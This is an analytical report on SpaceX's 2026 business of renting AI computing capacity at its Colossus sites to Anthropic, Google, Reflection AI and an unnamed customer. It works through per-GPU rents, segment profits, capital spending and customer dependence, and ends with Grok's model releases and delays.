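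Under the contract, SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver the GPUs, plus a one-month grace period. After that, Google could cancel immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less, according to PYMNTS. With 80,000 GPUs instead of 110,000, for instance, the fee would have dropped to about $670 million a month.

Google's contract seems to have continued past the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, wrote on October 29 that Google was paying about $920 million a month, and Udinmwen still described Google as a paying customer in late November. It's less clear whether SpaceX delivered every chip on time. Stanciuc's number matches the one in the June filing, so it may be the contract price rather than what Google paid.

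### Why Google paid twice as much per GPU

Dividing Google's annual fee by its number of chips gives a strikingly high hourly rent:

$11.04 billion ÷ (110,000 × 8,760) ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

Anthropic's original contract works out to $5.27, less than half as much. The age of the chips probably explains most of the gap. About 200,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs were the old Hoppers at Colossus 1, which lowered its average price. Google's chips were almost certainly newer, because Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1.

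One way to adjust for this is to compare prices by chip speed. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, and all of Google's chips are Blackwells, Google pays $4.58 per H100-equivalent hour, compared with $3.34 for Anthropic. On this measure, Google's rent is 37% higher than Anthropic's, instead of more than double.

Another way is to assume that Anthropic rented its Hoppers at roughly the market price. At the H100 and H200 rents used to test Wood's forecast, they would account for $4.3 billion of its $15 billion a year. The remaining $10.7 billion would pay for 125,000 Blackwells:

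$10.7 billion ÷ (125,000 × 8,760) ≈ $9.77 per GPU-hour

Google's $11.46 is only 17% above that. Anthropic's June expansion used GB200s, so if Google got GB300s, the improved version of Blackwell, some of the extra money paid for better hardware.

Google may also have paid more because it was in a hurry. Even after the adjustment for speed, Google's rent was above the $3.92 an hour that Amazon was charging for an H100 on demand, and on-demand prices are usually much higher than prices in multi-year contracts. A company that wants 110,000 GPUs within four months has few suppliers to choose from. Anthropic was in a hurry too, but it was taking an entire site that SpaceX had found difficult to use, which should have helped it negotiate.

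### Reflection AI and its two end dates

The next customer, Reflection AI, was much smaller. It is a startup founded by two former DeepMind researchers that develops open-source models. In June it agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 1, after a short ramp-up period, for GB300 chips and other hardware at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). At Google's rent per chip, that would pay for about 18,000 GPUs.

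Sources disagree about when the contract ends. Axios says it runs "through 2029", while Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, cites a Bloomberg report that it ends in May 2029. The total in Curry's own headline settles the matter fairly well:

- July 2026 to May 2029: 35 × $150 million = $5.25 billion
- July 2026 to December 2029: 42 × $150 million = $6.3 billion

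The $6.3 billion total therefore requires the later date. Anthropic's original contract was due to end in May 2029, so someone may have mixed up the two end dates.

Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, points out that Nvidia has invested in Reflection, which pays rent to SpaceX, which buys its chips from Nvidia. Some of Nvidia's investment can thus come back to it as sales. Such circular financing can make demand for chips look stronger than it is. The amounts are too small to matter much to SpaceX, since Reflection's $1.8 billion a year is only about 4% of the rent SpaceX had under contract by September.

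### Who is the unnamed customer?

On September 10, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company had signed another deal earlier that month. The customer would pay $1.11 billion a month from December 1, or about $13.3 billion a year. Johnsen didn't name the customer, but he said the deal made him more confident that SpaceX would reach its $100 billion revenue goal. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) treats the customer as a new one.

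It may have been Anthropic again. Under the June terms, Anthropic's contract was worth $43.75–46.25 billion over its full length. Documents that Reuters described in late September, a few weeks after Johnsen spoke, put the maximum at $84.5 billion. Suppose the unnamed contract lasts three years:

36 × $1.11 billion ≈ $40 billion

Adding that to the June total gives $83.7–86.2 billion, a range that includes the new maximum. A three-year contract starting on December 1 would end in November 2029, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that its terms extend "into 2029". Anthropic also expected to have all its SpaceX capacity by December, the month the unnamed contract begins. The amount, timing and end date all fit, but they aren't proof, because the contract's length is a guess and other combinations could produce a similar total.

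Microsoft is another candidate. SpaceX's AI unit held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to it, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, which cites people familiar with the matter. The timing would fit a contract signed in early September, but SpaceX has not named Microsoft as a customer, and The Information reported talks but no signed lease. It interpreted the talks as a sign of how fully Musk had embraced the neocloud business after initial reluctance.

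The Pentagon's role is even less certain. Fortune's July article connected it with SpaceX's computing business, but it isn't one of the named customers either. SpaceX won more than $6 billion in US government contracts in the second quarter, but none of that was for renting GPUs in Memphis. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the contracts were for Starshield, SpaceX's secure satellite network, and most of the money came from two Space Force awards for communications and sensing satellites.

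### $41 billion a year on paper

By September SpaceX had four contracts to add up. The table uses Anthropic's terms from June, because its October expansion was still to come.

| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | Site | Full fee from | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | 325,000 | Colossus 1 and 2 | July 2026 | $15.0 billion |
| Google | $0.92 billion | 110,000 | probably Colossus 2 | October 2026 | $11.0 billion |
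| Reflection AI | $0.15 billion | – | Colossus 2 | July 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| Unnamed | $1.11 billion | – | – | December 2026 | $13.3 billion |
| All | $3.43 billion | – | – | – | $41.2 billion |

*SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, reported that SpaceX's annual revenue from renting out AI capacity had reached $41.1 billion. The total is right, but "reached" is misleading because SpaceX was not yet earning that much. When Johnsen spoke, only Anthropic and Reflection owed their full fees, which under the published terms came to $1.4 billion a month, or $16.8 billion a year. Google was still paying a reduced fee, and the contract with the unnamed customer would not start for more than two months. SpaceX could begin earning the full amount only in December, and only if it delivered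 all the chips.

The customers can also leave early. SpaceX told investors that the contracts it signed in the second quarter added $14.1 billion in contracted sales, while the headline totals for Anthropic, Google and Reflection come to about $80 billion.

SpaceX was probably counting only the money that customers couldn't avoid paying. Anthropic's firm commitment under the June terms was about $6.5 billion, including the reduced fees, and Google's was at least $5.5 billion. Together these total about $12 billion, leaving about $2 billion for Reflection and for Google's reduced fees. If Reflection had been committed to the full $6.3 billion, the total would have exceeded $18 billion, so Reflection can probably leave early too.

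In June, Cape Fear Advisors objected to the headline totals for much the same reason. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in Fortune whether renting out computing power would become a permanent part of SpaceX's business or be a one-off.

SpaceX can also use the 90-day clause, but probably not when its customers would want to. Customers have more reason to leave when chips are plentiful, and SpaceX then has less use for an early exit. SpaceX might want its chips back during a shortage, but it can also charge more for them then. Unless Grok takes off, the clause therefore protects SpaceX best during a shortage, when it least needs the money.

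### What changed at Colossus 2

Renting out Colossus 1 had done Grok little harm. But every GPU SpaceX rented out at Colossus 2 was one its own researchers could have used to train Grok's next models.

Wccftech wrote in June that leasing Colossus 2 raised doubts about Grok's future. It said the site had more than 550,000 GPUs, on top of 220,000 at Colossus 1. The Colossus 2 figure is probably too high. Similar figures had circulated earlier for xAI's whole fleet, and *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the Colossus campus had 670,000 AI chips in all, using 1.29 gigawatts.

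SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google covered 435,000 of those 670,000 chips. If Reflection and the unnamed customer paid the same rent per chip as Google, they would take another 18,000 and about 133,000, bringing the total to about 586,000. That would leave about 84,000 for Grok, fewer than Colossus 1 had when it opened in 2024.

Then Anthropic's contract grew in October from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month. If it pays Google's rate for the additional chips, the extra $1.85 billion buys about 221,000 of them. The next calculation assumes that the unnamed contract is part of this expansion, to avoid counting it twice:

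325,000 + 221,000 + 110,000 + 18,000 = 674,000

By this estimate, SpaceX had promised its customers about as many GPUs as it had in September. If the unnamed customer is a separate company, the total rises to roughly 807,000.

SpaceX was adding chips quickly, though. It reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing power at the end of March and 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June. At about 2 kilowatts per GPU, that increase is enough for 200,000 more GPUs. The June figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for September, so the two are probably measuring different things. If SpaceX added another 200,000 GPUs between September and December, it would have between about 60,000 and 200,000 left for its own work. The upper end would match the number of GPUs in the fully built Colossus 1, with faster chips, but the lower end would be very tight for a company that also has to serve Grok to more than 100 million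 people.

The rentals didn't have to leave Grok short of computing power, but they made its supply depend on construction. SpaceX had promised its customers set amounts of computing power by set dates, and Google could cut its payments if the chips were late. Grok had no such contract, so if a delivery slipped, SpaceX had a strong financial incentive to supply the paying customers first.

The contracts also put a price on Grok's training. At Google's rent, using 100,000 GPUs for three months means giving up:

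100,000 × $11.46 × 2,190 hours ≈ $2.5 billion

Before the leases, SpaceX had to pay for the chips however well it used them, and a wasteful experiment didn't mean turning away a customer. Now it could compare each training run with an actual offer to rent the chips. Musk seems to have taken the comparison seriously. In November he warned that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop new AI, Udinmwen reported.

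### More dependent on Anthropic

Anthropic's expansion makes the $41 billion figure out of date. With the new terms, and everything delivered, SpaceX is due one of two amounts, depending on who the unnamed customer is:

| From December 2026 | Total per month | Total per year | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed contract is part of Anthropic's expansion | $4.17 billion | $50.0 billion | 74% |
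| The unnamed customer is another company | $5.28 billion | $63.4 billion | 59% |

In June, after the Google and Reflection deals, Anthropic's share was 54%. SpaceX spent the following months looking for other customers, but it became more dependent on Anthropic.

Musk has argued that SpaceX is still safer than other neoclouds because it also earns money from Starlink and rocket launches. In a post quoted by Stanciuc, he wrote that "debt markets have almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that rely on AI data centers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he's right, the shortage could last longer, because neoclouds that can't borrow can't build more data centers, which leaves customers with fewer providers to choose from.

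The largest technology companies don't have that problem, and some of them were becoming competitors. Fortune reported that Meta was in talks in July to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion. That month, Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD also announced up to 2 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic.

The first gigawatt from AMD is due in the first half of 2027, which is also when Anthropic can first leave SpaceX. It would provide about twice the power Anthropic was renting under the June contract, and Cape Fear Advisors expected Anthropic to use the capacity it had already paid for before using SpaceX's.

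## Whether renting turned losses into profit

Renting turned the AI segment's losses into a profit, though so far for only one quarter. The segment lost $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before the lease, and made $431 million in the third. It still lost $3.3 billion over the first nine months of the year, and in the third quarter SpaceX spent 38 times the segment's profit on new AI data centers and chips.

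### The segment's results since 2025

The table's figures come from SpaceX's own accounts. Those for 2025 are from its prospectus, as summarized by jmaietta and Tunguz. SpaceX renamed the segment "Super Intelligence" in the third quarter. It had not reported fourth-quarter results by early December.

| AI segment, millions of dollars | Revenue | Operating income | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
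| 2025 | 3,201 | −6,355 | about 12,700 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 818 | −2,469 | 7,723 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,561 | −1,257 | 15,828 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7,560 | 431 | 16,444 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 10,939 | −3,295 | 39,995 |

Some press reports gave a bigger loss for the second quarter. The $1.5 billion figure in The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company* was actually the loss for the same quarter of 2025.

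The early rent brought in much more than it added in costs. Between the first and second quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $1.74 billion and its costs by only $0.53 billion, because SpaceX already owned or leased the chips that Anthropic moved onto. The segment's research and development costs fell by $201 million while its cost of revenue rose by $650 million, probably because depreciation on the rented chips counted as a research cost while xAI used them for Grok and as a cost of revenue once Anthropic had them.

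In the next quarter, revenue rose by another $5.0 billion, but costs rose by $3.3 billion, so only about a third of the extra revenue became operating income. By then, SpaceX had bought Cursor and was bringing a lot of new equipment into service.

### How much of the revenue was rent

SpaceX doesn't report rental income separately. It divides its AI segment's revenue into advertising, nearly all of it from X, and "AI solutions and infrastructure", which combines rent with subscriptions to Grok, X and, since its purchase, Cursor. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $538 million and the other category $7.02 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

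The percentages that SpaceX disclosed for "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, allow a finer division:

| Millions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 343 | 367 | 538 |
| Anthropic's rent | 0 | about 1,520 | about 5,030 |
| Other rent, subscriptions and Cursor | 475 | about 670 | about 1,990 |

Reflection AI's contract accounts for $450 million of the last figure. Rent therefore came to at least $5.5 billion in the third quarter, or 72% of the segment's revenue.

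Rent's share of third-quarter revenue also has a rough upper limit. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) attributed $1.6 billion of revenue to the new cloud contracts, which leaves about $0.6 billion for subscriptions and other sales. If those sales didn't shrink in the third quarter, rent was at most $6.4 billion, or 85% of the total. The true share must be lower, since Cursor brought in some revenue and SpaceX reported greater use of Grok.

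KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters report, called this a business closer to a cloud provider's than an AI lab's, which is fair on these numbers. The segment's profit was small relative to its rental income, so a fall of 7% or 8% in that income would have put it back into loss.

### Why this isn't the profit of Colossus 1

Cathie Wood had predicted significant profitability "at Colossus", but the segment's results are a poor test of her prediction because they include X, Cursor, the rented part of Colossus 2, and the cost of developing Grok. Research and development alone cost $2.18 billion in the second quarter. SpaceX publishes no profit figure for either of its computing sites.

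The earlier estimates for Colossus 1 can be combined to give one. By chip speed, the site accounts for about $7.3 billion a year of Anthropic's original rent. Subtracting $1.4 billion of running costs and $3.6 billion of depreciation leaves:

7.3 − 1.4 − 3.6 = $2.3 billion a year, or about $0.6 billion a quarter

On that estimate, Colossus 1 made more profit in the third quarter than the entire segment did, so the rest of the segment lost money even with the rent from Colossus 2. The estimate relies on ARK's high figure for the cost of a data center, so the site's real profit may well have been larger.

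Wood's forecast therefore looks more accurate for the site than for the segment. Few people would call the segment's third-quarter operating margin of 5.7% "significant". Connectivity, the part of SpaceX that contains Starlink, had a margin of 45% in the same quarter.

### What depreciation and adjusted EBITDA do to the result

If SpaceX buys $1 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it has to pay for them at once or borrow the money. But it deducts only $50 million in depreciation when calculating each quarter's operating income.

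Adjusted EBITDA adds it back, along with share-based pay and restructuring charges. For the AI segment in the second quarter, in millions of dollars:

−1,257 + 1,885 + 516 + 2 = 1,146

So the segment was already profitable less than two months after the lease began, excluding the cost of its chips. Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2026) gives adjusted EBITDA of $8.8 billion for the whole company in the third quarter. If SpaceX added back about as much for its other two segments as it had in the previous quarter, the AI segment accounted for around $5.2 billion of that, or twelve times its operating income.

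Adjusted EBITDA is useful for judging how much cash the chips bring in once SpaceX has paid for them, but it is a bad measure of whether a neocloud makes money because it excludes the biggest expense. Operating income is a better measure, though it has problems too.

One problem is timing. Equipment that SpaceX has bought but not yet switched on normally causes no depreciation. Spread over five years, the $16.4 billion it spent on AI in the third quarter will eventually add:

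$16.4 billion ÷ 20 quarters ≈ $0.8 billion a quarter

That charge is nearly twice the segment's profit, and it comes from a single quarter of spending. The actual charge may be a bit lower because buildings last longer than chips, and the new equipment should also bring in rent.

Operating income also leaves out interest. SpaceX's interest expense was $629 million in the second quarter, including $327 million owed to related parties. Most of that $327 million probably comes from the chip leases from Valor, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. If the AI segment had to cover a similar amount out of its third-quarter profit, it would have about $100 million left.

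### Where the $4.4 billion came from

Many headlines in October were about SpaceX's company-wide profit. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Posts $4.4 Billion Profit as Capital Spending Exceeds Revenue* (2026) reported net income of $4.404 billion on revenue of $14.575 billion. But the company's three segments together had operating income of only $2.79 billion, with $2.37 billion from Connectivity and $0.43 billion from AI, while the rocket business roughly broke even.

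Net income also includes interest, gains and losses on investments, and taxes. These items lowered SpaceX's net income by about $0.4 billion in the second quarter and raised it by $1.6 billion in the third. If net interest expense was about the same in both quarters, other gains or tax credits must have contributed roughly $1.9 billion.

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) doesn't explain the gap. A rise in the price of bitcoin can't plausibly account for all of it, because SpaceX's holdings were worth only $1.1 billion at the end of June. The money wasn't rent, because SpaceX counts rent in operating income.

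The gains also account for most of the unexpected net income. SpaceX beat analysts' forecast of $2.33 billion in operating income by less than half a billion dollars, and their forecast of $1.57 billion in net income by $2.8 billion.

Gerut also misstates the result for the third quarter of 2025. The net loss was about $1.1 billion, not the $5.5 billion she gives, which is the size of the swing from that loss to the new profit.

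### Spending far ahead of income

Rental income makes SpaceX's reported results look much better, but it doesn't yet pay for the expansion. In the third quarter, AI capital expenditure was more than twice the AI segment's revenue. Even before depreciation, the segment's estimated earnings of $5.2 billion covered less than a third of that spending.

Investors reacted badly in August, when SpaceX published its first results as a public company. *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* (Peers) compared the company to a young startup because it had burned $16 billion in a quarter with $7.8 billion of revenue. The shares fell 13.6% the next day, according to The Primer Desk (2026), an unsigned analysis of the company's filings. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* attributed the fall to capital spending. In October, SpaceX reported even higher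 spending but also a profit, and its shares rose 6.6% in after-hours trading.

SpaceX is in no immediate danger of running out of money. It raised $85.7 billion from its share sale and $25 billion from a bond sale, and had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June. In the third quarter, capital expenditure exceeded adjusted EBITDA by about $10.8 billion. At that pace, the money would last a little over two years, ignoring interest and tax.

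The pace is unlikely to stay the same, though. Gerut cites forecasts that annual capital expenditure will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that debt will reach $350 billion in 2029.

### Payback in less than a year

SpaceX says in its defense that the new chips quickly pay for themselves. Johnsen, the finance chief, told analysts in August that current terms gave "a less than one-year payback on our new capital deployments for compute", Sriram reported for Reuters.

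Google's contract covers 110,000 GPUs, which need about 0.22 gigawatts. At ARK's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $13.2 billion. Google pays $11.0 billion a year, so its payments would cover that cost in about 14 months.

SpaceX may build more cheaply than that. The draft prospectus figure that Morningstar reported, $2.7 million per megawatt, is about a seventh of what ARK allowed for a building with its power and cooling. With that figure, and ARK's prices for the chips and other computing equipment, Google's share costs about $9.4 billion:

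$9.4 billion ÷ $11.0 billion ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

Johnsen's claim is therefore plausible for the newest contracts, if payback means dividing cost by revenue and ignoring expenses. But Google can leave after paying the full fee for six months, which would cover a little under 60% of the lower cost. To recover the rest, SpaceX needs Google to stay for at least another four months or to find another tenant at a similar price.

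Johnsen was more cautious about spending, and said to expect similar capital expenditure in each of the next two quarters, according to Fortune (2026). The third quarter's total was in line with his forecast, at $19.6 billion, slightly above the second's. SpaceX has also warned that the AI business will need sustained investment before it can make consistent profits.

Musk defended the spending by saying that SpaceX would reach $1 trillion in revenue in 2030, a year earlier than he had expected. In August, analysts' average forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue was $45.9 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). To reach $1 trillion from there, revenue would have to more than double each year, on average, for four years.

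The plan for new data centers gives some idea of where such a number could come from. SpaceX is aiming for up to 20 gigawatts of AI power and cooling capacity by the end of 2027, though S&P Global describes 15 as more realistic. Google's rent works out to about $50 billion a year per gigawatt:

20 × $50 billion = $1 trillion

The same capacity would bring in $300 billion at the $15 billion per gigawatt that ARK assumed for a typical neocloud. Musk may have calculated his figure some other way, but rent would reach it only if today's shortage prices held while SpaceX's own capacity grew roughly fourteenfold, which seems very unlikely to me.

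The nearer target is easier to believe. Johnsen said SpaceX was on track for a revenue run rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026, or about $8.3 billion in December. Revenue averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Anthropic's expanded contract should add $1.4 billion a month, Google's full fee up to $0.9 billion, and the unnamed customer $1.1 billion, which would be enough to reach the target. If the unnamed customer is Anthropic, the total is only $7.2 billion, and growth at Starlink and elsewhere would have to supply the rest.

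### A few customers who can all leave in the spring

Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter and about two-thirds of its AI segment's revenue. SpaceX has also relied on the US government, which accounted for 20.9% of its revenue in 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026) presented that share as a serious weakness. But the government has few other ways to get its satellites into orbit, whereas Anthropic also buys computing power from Amazon, Google and others.

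SpaceX says it could easily rent the chips to someone else. That was probably true of Colossus 1 alone in 2026. Finding other customers would be much harder for everything Anthropic is now due to rent, which is over half a million GPUs by the earlier estimate.

The exit dates for Google and Anthropic are also close together, between the start of April and the end of May 2027. Under SpaceX's definition of "contracted sales", the $14.1 billion it reported for the second quarter covers only the periods that neither side can cancel. Johnsen said SpaceX had signed another $6.7 billion of contracts by early August. Even if none of that could be cancelled, the total of $20.8 billion was less than SpaceX spent on AI equipment in the first half of the year.

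The Primer Desk considers this mismatch the central weakness of the AI business, since SpaceX must meet its capital commitments even if customers cancel their contracts. So far, however, customers have expanded their contracts instead. Anthropic could have given notice in August but more than doubled its contract.

### Falling rents against a continuing shortage

If everyone stays and SpaceX delivers on time, the segment's profit should grow quickly. From December, customers owe at least $4.17 billion a month, or $12.5 billion a quarter, which is about $6 billion more than the highest estimate of rent for the third quarter. Suppose SpaceX spends another $16 billion on AI in the fourth quarter. Depreciating everything it bought from April to December over five years would add at most $2.4 billion a quarter. If its other costs don't change, operating income comes to:

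0.4 + 6.1 − 2.4 ≈ $4 billion a quarter

A one-third fall in rents would cut rental income by $4.2 billion a quarter and eliminate the entire profit. Such a fall is quite possible when the contracts come up for renewal. According to the earlier estimates, Google and Anthropic are paying well above the market average, and both have new capacity of their own coming.

Data from SemiAnalysis support a more favorable view, at least of the older chips. The firm put the average rent for an H100 at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, four years after Nvidia announced the chip. Running Colossus 1 costs $1.4 billion a year, or about $0.73 per GPU-hour. Rents could fall by more than two-thirds from that average before SpaceX would save money by switching the chips off, though by then it would no longer be earning enough to replace them.

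How long the shortage lasts depends on who ultimately pays for AI. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview with Ben Thompson that businesses outside the technology sector will eventually have to buy enough AI to justify the investment. SpaceX doesn't say how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses, and its named tenants are all AI developers. Some of the rent still comes indirectly from other businesses, because Anthropic pays it partly out of what ordinary companies pay for Claude. If those companies cut back, SpaceX would be affected within a few months.

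The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic about the industry. It estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 but will get at most $3.6 trillion in AI-related revenue, and it expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by then, EconoTimes reported. Starlink's profits might help SpaceX survive a slump that bankrupts smaller neoclouds, but they wouldn't protect the return on the chips SpaceX bought at 2026 prices.

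Sridhar Tayur's warning that the rental income might be a one-off still applies after the third quarter. SpaceX has had only one full quarter of large-scale rental income, earned when its biggest customer was short of computing power and had few other suppliers. The contracts up for renewal in the spring will be a much better test, because Anthropic and Google will then be able to compare SpaceX's prices with those of newly built data centers.

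## What happened to Grok after the lease

SpaceX kept developing Grok. Between July and September 2026 it released three new models, one of which briefly caught up with OpenAI, and it bought a coding company for $60 billion in shares to help improve the next ones. Progress then slowed. In early December Grok 4.8 was still in testing, Grok 5 was more than eight months late, and SpaceX had closed or shrunk several other Grok projects.

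Many commentators had expected less of Grok. The day after the lease, Fortune (2026) described it as the start of Musk's move from the model race to "being the landlord of AI". In June, after SpaceX began renting out Colossus 2 as well, Saleem asked in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* whether the company considered Grok a lost cause, since free Chinese models might turn AI into a commodity.

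### Three models in three months

The first new model after the lease was Grok 4.5, which SpaceX and Tesla were testing privately by June 28, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave July 9 as the date for public access. xAI trained the 1.5-trillion-parameter model partly on data from Cursor. Musk wrote that in early tests it performed close to Anthropic's Opus, and perhaps better.

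Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that combines nine benchmarks into one score, gave Grok 4.5 a 56, up from 38 for Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 5 had a 63 in August, although Anthropic may have released it after Musk made his comparison.

Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) also found it cheap to use. (SpaceXAI was xAI's name at the time.) Grok 4.6 needed about half as many steps as Opus 5 and a quarter of the input tokens on a test of long office tasks, though Opus 5 did the work better.

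| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Parameters | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Released in July | 1.5 trillion | 56 |
| Grok 4.6 | Released August 12 | probably 1.5 trillion | 61 |
| Grok 4.7 | Released September 21 | more than Grok 4.6 | – |
| Grok 4.8 | In testing | 2.5 trillion | – |
| Grok 5 | In training | possibly 6 or 10 trillion | – |

In xAI's own comparison, published in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five of seven benchmarks and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on three. It did best on legal work and electrical engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 57.9% on long command-line tasks, compared with 38.0% for Grok 4.7, and also won on CursorBench, a coding test owned by a company SpaceX had just bought. Grok 4.7 cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.1.

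These were good results, but in June Musk had promised that SpaceX would release a model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.6 arrived on schedule but was apparently a further-trained version of Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer round of supplemental training, followed by training on examples that Grok 4.5 had generated. Grok 4.7 did have a new base model, but no successor came out in October or November.

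SiliconANGLE called Grok 4.5 SpaceX's largest model, which is probably wrong. Musk said in 2025 that Grok 5 was planned to have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, so those models had about 3 trillion. If so, xAI got much better results from a model half their size, mainly through better data and training.

### Grok 4.8 and the wait for Grok 5

On November 10, someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. He replied that it was "not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

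When Musk said this, Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. Its results were still improving, but he said its current state didn't impress him, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He planned to give it to some users of Grok Bot, an assistant that can work in Slack and draft emails, and then spend another week or two refining it.

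That period passed without a public release. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported on November 29 that the model still had no price, benchmark results or release date. A teaser image then started a rumor of a December 9 launch, but Schock (2026) notes in *Grok 4.8* that the rumor rests on one person's interpretation of a faint "9" in the picture.

Grok 5 is much further behind schedule. Musk had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still unavailable on December 7, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. In April, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5.

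His two-to-three-month forecast runs until about February 10, 2027, so it hasn't failed yet. His record gives reason to doubt it, and his target may also change. In August, Grok 4.6 was two points behind Opus 5, but by November Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. 新智元 reports that people were already sharing what they believed were test results from an Opus 5.6.

Did the leases delay Grok 5? A rough calculation suggests they weren't the main cause. Suppose the model has 6 trillion parameters but uses only a tenth of them for each token, as many large models do, and xAI trains it on 60 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the run needs:

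6 × 0.6 trillion × 60 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That takes about 25 days on 100,000 Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second, at a Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40%. It takes 91 days at the 11% that xAI reportedly averaged in the spring. Reinforcement learning and failed attempts would add to both figures. Inefficient software could therefore delay xAI by months even if it had plenty of chips.

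Musk gave software as one reason for Grok 4.8's delay. xAI spent roughly six to eight months rewriting, in C and C++, the programs it uses to train and run its models, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship. If the new programs work well, Grok 5 should benefit too. The rewrite began in the spring of 2026, which suggests that SpaceX did not intend to leave model development.

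### Cursor and Musk's August address

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor around August 15. That day Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. *Not 'Used to Losing'*, a Gizmodo article (Pearl, 2026), attributes the account to five anonymous insiders. Musk contrasted the unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their industries.

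He said this three days after Grok 4.6 came out, so he evidently didn't think one good benchmark score had closed the gap.

The purchase of Cursor is strong evidence of continued effort on Grok, though slightly weaker than the price suggests, because Cursor also offers rivals' models and could keep earning money if Grok failed. But even before the purchase closed, xAI was using Cursor to promote Grok. It made Grok 4.6 available there on the day the model was released and doubled customers' usage limits for a week.

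DevOps.com reported in December that SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The name is confusing because xAI already had a separate coding tool with that name. It also had a model called grok-build-0.1, which it withdrew from developers on November 19. That withdrawal was unrelated to the future of the coding business.

### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

Musk used this phrase, the name of a group chat, in August. In November it appeared in headlines as if it were his new strategy.

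Musk posted figures showing how far SpaceX was behind in a chat with hundreds of the company's AI engineers, and briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The New York Times broke the story on November 23, citing three people with knowledge of the matter and internal messages it had seen. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) summarizes it in detail in Chinese, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also describes the phrase as a chat name.

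He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was losing could be fired, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. Some engineers had to explain every week why they needed their chips. The warning became public in November but may also date from August, since IT之家 describes it right after the renaming and gives no separate date.

Musk was threatening the people who build Grok over efficiency, so the name reads more like a taunt than a plan. If he had decided to stop competing, he could simply have rented out their chips.

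According to IT之家, xAI used less than half of Colossus 1's computing power in 2025, and several executives urged Musk to rent out the rest. He refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026.

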